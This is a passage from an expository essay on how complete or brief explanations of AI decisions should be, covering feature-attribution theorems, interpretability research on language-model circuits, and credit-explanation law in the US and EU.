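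These explanations were designed to mislead, but ordinary methods could produce similar ones by accident. A sparsity penalty could drop race if another feature carried nearly the same information, and a method that learns which features readers want to see could drop it systematically. Zachary Lipton warned in 2016 that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

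### Scores that add up

Feature attribution can leave out important information even though a full chart gives every feature a score and the scores account for the whole output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such scores may provide no information about some of the questions people most want to answer with them.

Their result covers every method that satisfies additive completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from the baseline to the case.

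Additive scores can be complete without showing how a model responds to small changes in a feature. Suppose three lenders use models that consider only income. All three models output 0.40 for someone with the baseline income of $30,000 and 0.60 for an applicant who earns $50,000. Additive completeness then requires her income to get a score of +0.20 from each lender, so the three charts are identical. But a small raise could increase the first model's output and help her, leave the second's unchanged, and lower the third's and hurt her. If a fourth model output 0.40 at both incomes, her income would get a score of zero even if the output rose steeply just above $50,000.

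The theorem generalizes this. Suppose somebody looks only at the scores and tries to tell whether the output would rise or fall with a feature. Then

worst-case chance of being right when it rises + worst-case chance of being right when it falls ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof works because the scores also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the case being explained. Changing the model's behavior elsewhere, while keeping it fixed near the case, can give a feature any score.

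The theorem assumes that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, which is reasonable for neural networks but not if we know, for example, that the model is linear. It also concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for networks trained in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether to raise or lower a feature, and whether small changes in it mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Methods that look only at the model's behavior near the case, such as LIME, sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did so on images.

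Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's result. The scores were correct, but they measure something other than whether a criterion affects the result.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To learn what would happen if Maria had a typical debt ratio, the bank can enter one and read the new score. That number is far less complete than her chart, but it is enough to answer the question.

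### Making omissions less harmful

Starting with a short explanation and letting readers ask for more can reduce the harm. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other law students a tool that could answer questions about the bail model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. But this works only if readers know what to ask. Daniel had already been given another reason, so nothing prompted him to ask about his debt. Readers also have to make the effort. In the music study, people seldom consulted the overview of the whole process, although those who did were the most likely to describe the process correctly.

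Presenting the details in steps doesn't necessarily make them easier to absorb. Anik and Bunt found that doing so made people feel they had learned more but did not effectively reduce their mental effort. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a web page about the same study, reports that it did reduce mental effort, but the published paper's abstract contradicts this.

An explainer can also state what the explanation leaves out. The bank could write to Maria, "Your debt ratio and late payments account for nearly all of the difference between you and a typical applicant. The age of your accounts and your income had small effects." The extra sentence keeps her from thinking that the model considered only two facts. *Position* similarly argues that researchers should specify which aspects of a model's behavior an explanation covers and why that is enough for its purpose.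 In its example, a heat map correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram, but the radiologist has already found the lesion, and the map doesn't help with the diagnosis or with what to do next.

Such statements probably have to be specific. The researchers had told the law students that the rules they saw described only correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw rules without race and gender trusted the model anyway. A note that the model also used race and gender would presumably have had more effect, but anyone with a reason to hide this would leave the note out.

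The right length also depends on what the explanation is for. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with investing experience to rate the importance of 12 properties on a five-point scale. Completeness averaged 4.28 for auditing a model but only 3.34 for making a decision with its help. Compactness, which means giving only necessary information, averaged 2.84 for auditing and 3.09 for decisions. Compactness scored higher than completeness for only one use, learning roughly what an AI system can and can't do (3.58 compared with 3.45).

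Across all uses, compactness ranked second to last. Ease of understanding ranked much higher, which suggests that people don't value brevity for its own sake. Openness about an explanation's limitations ranked second, just behind faithfulness. But these are opinions about imagined situations, and people might choose differently if they had to read the explanations.

A more direct way to choose the length is to test a list against its purpose. Chen and colleagues point out that if a loan applicant acts on the features in an explanation, the outcome should change. A letter that gives only Maria's debt ratio fails this test, but adding her late payments is enough to pass it. A reviewer vetting a model before a lender uses it should be willing to read much more. The reviewer needs all ten reasons in the case of the lender with ten reasons to refuse people, because the two-item list is wrong about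 exactly those applicants who were refused only because of a rare problem.

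## How do the two requirements apply to the internal workings of language models?

A loan reviewer already knows what a debt ratio is, but researchers must work out what the numbers inside a language model stand for before using them to explain anything. This is the task of mechanistic interpretability. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, divides it into two steps. Researchers first look for features, which are internal building blocks that each stand for something a person can recognize, such as basketball. They then look for circuits, the paths by which features act on each other and produce an output.

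Unambiguity requires each feature to have one meaning and each behavior to have one circuit. Selectivity requires the circuit to contain only the parts that matter for that behavior.

### Splitting neurons into features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they become active in unrelated contexts, so they don't work well as features even though they are the obvious choice. The usual hypothesis about the cause, called superposition, is that models have more concepts than neurons, so they store each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

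Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three concepts: bread as the activations (1, 0), tax as (0, 1) and rain as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both bread and rain, so nobody can tell from that neuron alone whether the text is about bread or rain.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

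f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of neuron activations, f is a much longer list of feature activations, and x̂ is x as rebuilt from those features. The function σ typically turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the parameters W and b to make x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero.

Sparsity makes the reading of the activations definite but doesn't guarantee that it is right. In the example, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean rain, or bread and tax at 0.7 each. Both readings rebuild x exactly, but the autoencoder will choose rain because that reading needs only one feature. If the text was about a tax on bread, this choice is a mistake, much like the one people made when they preferred a single alien disease to a more likely pair of diseases.

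Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a unique set of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that in the simple case where all activations lie along one line, infinitely many autoencoders reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these can use features that point in almost entirely unrelated directions.

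The size of the autoencoder also affects what its features mean. Ameisen and colleagues, who used a related method, wrote twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". No feature was active for all twelve, and the features became more specific as the researchers increased their number.

### Testing a label

To label a feature, a person or a language model usually reads the texts where it is most active and describes what they have in common. A second reader can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. Ameisen and colleagues found their features more interpretable than neurons on two measures scored by language models, even when they ignored the neurons' weaker activations. They still trusted labels written by people more than automatic ones.

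Addition shows how a label can be wrong, because researchers can check the label on every possible problem. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that stood for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but at first they thought it stood for any sum ending in 5. If such a feature is active whichever number comes first, it responds to 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. If the wrong label were right, it would respond to 1,000. All 200 sums do end in 5, so the wrong label would get a perfect score on a test that used only problems where the feature was active. The test therefore also has to include problems where the feature is inactive. Few topics are as easy to check as addition, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels for something like refusals to be worse.

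A label that meets both requirements still doesn't show that the model learned the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features even in networks with random weights.

### One behavior, many circuits

Even if every feature had one meaning, several circuits could explain the same behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

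Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is the hallway light with two switches instead of ten. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same outputs, so one has to look inside the network to find out which it uses.

Méloux and colleagues first tested every part of the network as a circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found 536 on average, or about 45,500 in total.

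Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry out its steps. They tested each possible match by copying an activation from one run of the network into another. For example, if a neuron stands for "A or B", copying its activation from a run where only A is on into a run where both are off should change the output from 0 to 1. They tried two algorithms on the same network and found 159 ways to match them to neurons that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

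As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single neuron count as separate explanations. The two XOR algorithms, however, are different accounts of what the network does. It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, and language models must compute far more. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

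When several explanations fit, one option is to choose the simplest. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one still remained, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case where the two smallest explanations are mirror images, so no preference for simplicity can decide between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) favors judging explanations by virtues such as simplicity, but acknowledges that how to measure simplicity is an open question.

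Another reply is to restrict how researchers may map activations to the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that without such limits the test is uninformative, because a complicated enough mapping can match a network to almost any algorithm. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this, but assumes that the network stores its features linearly.

Another option is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues consider it defensible to ask only that an explanation help people predict or control a model. That seems enough for an engineer who wants to change one behavior and can check the result, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know how the model will act in a new situation, where two explanations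 that have agreed so far may make different predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, as one would report both of Daniel's reasons.

### Rival circuits in language models

After the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires. For each of several such riddles in three small language models, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the riddle's intermediate step (Simba, in the *Lion King* riddle). Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough that all of them could be tested.

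Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the wrong answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common had the same effect. Each subset is a counterfactual, as when a lender refuses only people with both problems and fixing either one is enough. Separate subsets were more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

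Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a sequence-copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance.

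*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analyst's choices instead of the words, and its results were much less reassuring. The study used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a task like completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The analysis settings all came from published software. Mahale summarized each resulting circuit in a short standard statement of which layers contributed most and how many components were involved. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of settings. In the most common statement, the early layers contributed most, and in the next most common, the late layers did. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behavior agreed hardly more than chance (a kappa of 0.015).

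The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues kept the same definition of success throughout, whereas Mahale varied several choices, of which the measure of success had the most influence. As with feature attribution, analysts who use different measures are partly answering different questions. But this explains only some of the disagreement, since 59% of pairs still differed when the measure was the same. Even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in which layers mattered most. Both studies used narrow tasks and models far smaller than today's best, so they don't show how common such disagreement is in practice.

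### How many features are enough?

Here, the number of features active at each token directly measures selectivity. The resulting loss is the share of the variation in the neurons' activity that those features don't reproduce.

Recent figures mostly come from transcoders. These are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they predict a layer's output from its input, so researchers can replace the neurons with them. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the table includes their results.

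| Model | Features available | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

In each row, a tiny fraction of the available features (about 3 in 10,000 for Qwen) accounts for most of the activity. The rows aren't a ranking, because the models and texts differ.

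Reducing the remaining error is hard. Zhuo and colleagues found that

unexplained share ∝ k^−0.13

where k is the average number of active features per layer. Doubling k reduces the unexplained share by about 9%, which would bring 27% down to only 25%. If the formula held indefinitely, halving the unexplained share would take about 200 times as many active features, though they tested only values of k from 5 to 20. A curve of this shape never levels off, so unlike the lender with two common problems and eight rare ones, the model gives the analyst no natural place to stop.

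The losses also vary by layer. With ten features in every layer, the unexplained share was below 12% in the first few layers but above 40% in the middle layers (15 to 19). Zhuo and colleagues improved the result slightly by letting the method move features from easy layers to hard ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features in the middle layers, so a short explanation may leave out the most in the layers that readers most need explained.

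Sparsity can have drawbacks that reconstruction error doesn't measure. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features. With about 32 active features, they explained 76% of the variation, more than a rival method, but some of their features were nearly duplicates. An explanation might then cite one feature when an almost identical one would have worked equally well.

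### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model produces a particular token. They first replaced the model's neurons with transcoder features. This replacement model only roughly matches the original. For the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy cases.

To explain a model's response to a single prompt, researchers can add the part of each layer's output that the features miss back in as an "error node". They also keep the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another, as it was in the original run. The output then matches the original exactly. This match resembles additive completeness and guarantees equally little, because whatever the features fail to explain is counted as error.

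An attribution graph shows the result. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of the arrow from one feature to another is

activation of the first feature × weight of the connection between them

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, then

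B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten and all but one arrow in 500.

Two scores measure how much of the computation the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. The completeness score, which uses "completeness" in another sense, is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight for influential nodes. Suppose the output depends on a chain of three features, and the output and each feature get 90% of their input from the previous step and 10% from errors. The completeness score is 0.90, but the replacement score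 is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because errors can enter at any of the four steps.

Recent scores show the same gap. Averaged over 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues' method scored 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement, so more than a third of the influence still involved an error somewhere, before any pruning. The type of transcoder that Anthropic had used did slightly worse, scoring 0.90 and 0.59 on the same model with 25% more active features.

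When pruned nodes count as errors too, the completeness score shows the cost of a shorter graph. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Fifty-five nodes are still too many for most readers, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw diagrams with a few boxes. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behavior the diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

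The researchers checked whether the parts shown in the graph are real. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. More generally, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model.

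### What the graphs leave out

The graphs' most serious omission is attention. They show what information moved between tokens, but not why. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and answered "B". In the graph, this answer comes from a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". This is accurate but doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless.

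Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity is the main cause of an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. The researchers found these suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Errors can also hide a computation completely. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

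Some of what remains in a graph may be false. In one example, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven features, all for Copenhagen. A graph made with a cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph was easier to read, but it hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the language model itself contains that loop, the shorter graph is unsound as well as incomplete.

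The training objective may encourage such shortcuts, since it penalizes one early feature that contributes to many layers less than several separate features. Zhuo and colleagues cite a 2026 critique in which Lange and others argue that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. Zhuo and colleagues' own results fit part of this critique, since the third layer was easy to reconstruct but received almost as many features as the hardest layers.

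### What carries over from simple classifiers

The need for a foil applies almost unchanged to a model's internal workings. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model chose between two capitals, such as Paris and Stockholm. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their activations from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons were necessary for the result, like the oxygen in the Challenger explosion, but they didn't explain why the answer was Paris rather than Stockholm. Ameisen and colleagues similarly suggest leaving out features that are active for every prompt of a given kind, such as a feature that marks the prompt as a math problem.

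A few causes can still determine the main outcome. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model's network can reproduce its predictions for the most likely next tokens.

Reporting every sufficient reason worked for Daniel, but it isn't realistic for language models. Méloux and colleagues could list the rival explanations only because their networks had a handful of neurons. Yavuz could test every subset only after choosing 12 neurons, so the results don't cover alternatives among the other neurons.

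In circuit tracing, information losses also accumulate as researchers replace neurons with features, label the features, prune the graph and reduce it to a diagram. The scores measure the losses from the replacement and the pruning, but not mistakes in the labels or what the final diagram omits. The bank's letter to Maria, by contrast, only leaves out some of four known facts, and the bank can calculate the effect of each omission.

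Unlike the bank's applicants, researchers can change a feature inside the model and see whether the explanation predicted the result. This doesn't show whether other people would understand the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. *Position* surveys 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024, of which 19% were about mechanistic interpretability and only 11% included a user study. Researchers could test attribution graphs on readers, just as the bank could test its letters on applicants.

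## What do laws on automated decisions require an explanation to include?

The law partly determines what a bank's letter to a refused applicant contains. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, and people in the European Union can demand an explanation of some automated decisions under data protection law. The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, which probably has no practical effect yet. Legislators faced the same choice between a short, clear explanation and a full one that arises in explainable AI, though they didn't use the field's terms.

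### Principal reasons in American credit law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the statement of reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low. If Maria's bank wrote only that she scored 0.40 and needed 0.60, the letter would be true and unambiguous, but it wouldn't comply because it would leave out what lowered her score.

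The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator in charge of Regulation B, covers refusals in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on the regulation. The CFPB writes that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but it sets no fixed number. It requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender must not leave out any principal reason.

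The figure of four is only advice, but lenders must not leave out a principal reason, so an applicant with six principal reasons against her should get all six. But the commentary doesn't define "principal", so a lender who prefers a short letter can treat two of the six as minor. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relies on a credit score must disclose the key factors that lowered it, up to a limit of four, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. The lender must still give the reasons for the refusal.

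Regulation B thus requires selectivity and soundness, but not completeness. Its demand for unambiguity is weaker, since reasons have to be specific but lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, they may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most readers will guess that this means too short, but "number of credit cards" could mean too many or too few.

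### How lenders turn scores into reasons

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to derive reasons from such a score. Both calculate a shortfall for each factor and select the factors with the largest ones:

shortfall = average points in a comparison group − applicant's points

The comparison group can be all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

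Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant gets 130:

| Factor | Her points | Average, barely accepted | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 30 | 45 | 15 | 70 | 40 |
| Late payments | 20 | 50 | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Age of accounts | 30 | 55 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Income | 50 | 50 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| Total | 130 | 200 | 70 | 230 | 100 |

If the lender gives the rejected applicant two reasons, it will cite late payments and young accounts when it compares her with applicants who were barely accepted, but debt and late payments when it compares her with all applicants. The CFPB accepts both methods. The lender chooses the comparison group, which serves as the foil, and does not have to tell her which one it used.

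Neither method checks whether the cited factors are enough to change the decision. If she matched the barely accepted applicants on late payments and account age, she would have 185 points and the lender would refuse her again. If she matched the average applicant on debt and late payments, she would have 205 and get the loan.

For a scorecard, Maria's shortfalls against all applicants are her Shapley values with the signs reversed, so a lender that moves from scorecards to machine learning might naturally use SHAP. The CFPB's methods assume that each factor has its own points, but Maria's debts and late payments interact. Her late payments lower her score by 0.28, 0.16 or 0.04, depending on which of the three effects the bank calculates. If it uses 0.04, they matter no more than her young accounts, and the bank could argue that they weren't a principal reason. The commentary doesn't specify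 which calculation to use.

### Complex models and vague reasons

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defense. It warned in a footnote that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate these explanations, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

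The CFPB demanded fidelity but didn't set a threshold. High average fidelity wouldn't be enough, because each applicant has a right to accurate reasons. Rules like BETA's, which gave about one patient in seven a different label from the network's, would give inaccurate reasons in those cases.

The CFPB's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons for refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB says that a lender doesn't comply by ticking the closest reason if it is inaccurate or too broad. If a model refuses somebody because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't good enough, even if the lender thinks the profession matters because of what she will earn. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should give details such as the type of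 shop or goods.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal isn't necessarily final, but the CFPB will not enforce or rely on them in the meantime, according to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The consumer-law organization NCLC (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the circulars in court.

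The underlying duties remain because they come from the act and Regulation B. The regulation changed on July 21, 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, which cover discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programs. None of them concerns the reasons for a refusal. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade-press column by a mortgage-industry executive, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same content as the 2022 one, but he may have confused the two.

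ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows how exact a reason has to be. A non-permanent resident earned enough for a mortgage, but the bank refused the loan because it couldn't determine whether the income would continue. The journal advised the bank not to write "insufficient income", which would be inaccurate, and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead.

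### "Meaningful information" in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means and the decision significantly affects them, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company must answer concisely, intelligibly and in clear and plain language. The GDPR doesn't mention principal reasons.

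The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these phrases in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. This explanation was short and clear but probably false, because the information the agency gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had led to her refusal.

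An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get far more: the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert thought the agency should also give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Like the CFPB, the Court held that a complex system doesn't excuse a company from explaining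 it.

The Court reasoned that an explanation should enable people to exercise their right to contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons. This gives companies a basis for selection that Regulation B lacks. They should choose the information that someone needs to contest the decision, which may not be the factors with the largest scores.

The ruling requires fidelity ("actually applied"), clarity and brevity, but it doesn't specify how many reasons to give or how to test accuracy. It also doesn't resolve the tension between the right to all relevant information about the procedure and principles and the requirement that companies be concise. As one solution, the Court suggested that for assessments like CK's, the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, telling her to what extent different data would have led to a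 different result.

Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person affected may see. An authority can get a more complete explanation than that person does and use it to check whether the one they received is true. Credit agencies also can't avoid the duty to explain by leaving the final decision to a client. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under a 2023 ruling on the German agency SCHUFA, a score counts as an automated decision if the client draws strongly on it.

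### The AI Act's "main elements"

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers significant decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness, if the person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also applies when an employee makes the final decision using the system's output. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides such a right, so the GDPR remains the main rule for fully automated refusals.

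"Main elements" requires the explanation to be selective, and "clear" rules out at least the vaguest wording. The article doesn't define a main element. It also has no equivalent of the Court's "actually applied", although an explanation that misdescribed the decision could hardly be meaningful.

Applicants probably can't use Article 86 before December 2, 2027, although the article itself wasn't postponed and has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the act's general start date. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter until December 2, 2027, for credit assessment and the other uses on the same list. Systems already in use by that date fall under the act only if their design changes significantly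 afterwards, so a bank that kept its old model might not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 for years.

### A refusal on several grounds

None of these texts deals directly with a case like Maria's, but they suggest how several possible letters would fare.

| What the bank tells Maria | Regulation B | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Her score was too low | Fails | Fails |
| Her credit history | Fails | Probably fails |
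| Her debt ratio | Probably fails | Fails |
| Her debt ratio and late payments | Complies | Probably fails |
| With a typical debt ratio and no late payments, she would have gotten the loan; the bank also used her income and the age of her accounts | Probably complies | Probably complies |

In the United States, the CFPB requires a lender to name overdue debts if they were the reason for denying credit, so "your credit history" is not specific enough. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant who has a high debt ratio and late payments. Naming both is enough, because Regulation B allows a notice to omit minor grounds. Naming only the debt ratio leaves out what looks like a principal reason, unless the bank can defend the calculation that makes her late payments minor.

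European law seems to require more, because Maria has to be able to understand which of her data the bank used. That includes her income and the age of her accounts, even though they hardly affected the result. Adding them takes one clause, but a bank that used forty factors would need a long list. It could perhaps keep the letter short by putting the list in an appendix, but the Court didn't say so.

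Daniel's lender refuses anyone with a low income or high debt, and its first letter to him mentioned only his income. Whether that letter complied with Regulation B may depend on how the lender's program works. When a single negative factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. When an applicant fails one component of a system that combines scoring with human judgment, the reasons must come from the component he failed. If the program checked both facts, Daniel's debt was presumably a principal reason too, and the letter should have included it. But if the program checked his income first and stopped there, his debt played no part in the decision. The lender could then have complied both times it refused him, since the first letter was accurate and mentioning his debt could have broken the rule that reasons must match the factors considered.

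The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested would have helped Daniel more, because it would have included both facts. But some decisions have several counterfactuals, and the Court didn't say whether a company must mention them all.

### Matching legal duties to technical measures

Several researchers have tried to connect such duties with properties that engineers can measure. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, propose five technical and five legal requirements for explanations and map them onto each other, with links to the AI Act where possible. The technical requirements are:

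- low complexity, such as few conditions in a rule;
- fidelity;
- accuracy, the share of cases in which the explanation predicts the true outcome;
- robustness, meaning similar explanations for similar cases;
- homogeneity, meaning equal fidelity for different groups of people.

Homogeneity fits the anti-discrimination purpose of American credit law particularly well. If a bank's explanations were right for 95% of men but only 80% of women, their average fidelity could look good even though women got false reasons far more often than men.

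The list is less helpful for unambiguity and selectivity. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues link low complexity to the demand for selective explanations, but counting conditions measures only parsimony. None of the five measures shows whether an explanation gives one definite reason. They also argue that explanations produced after the fact can never have perfect fidelity because they approximate the model. That is true of surrogates but not of counterfactuals, which a bank can check exactly by running the model again.

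Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. The bank can prove that Maria's debts lowered her score without showing that they should have lowered it.

### True reasons that don't help

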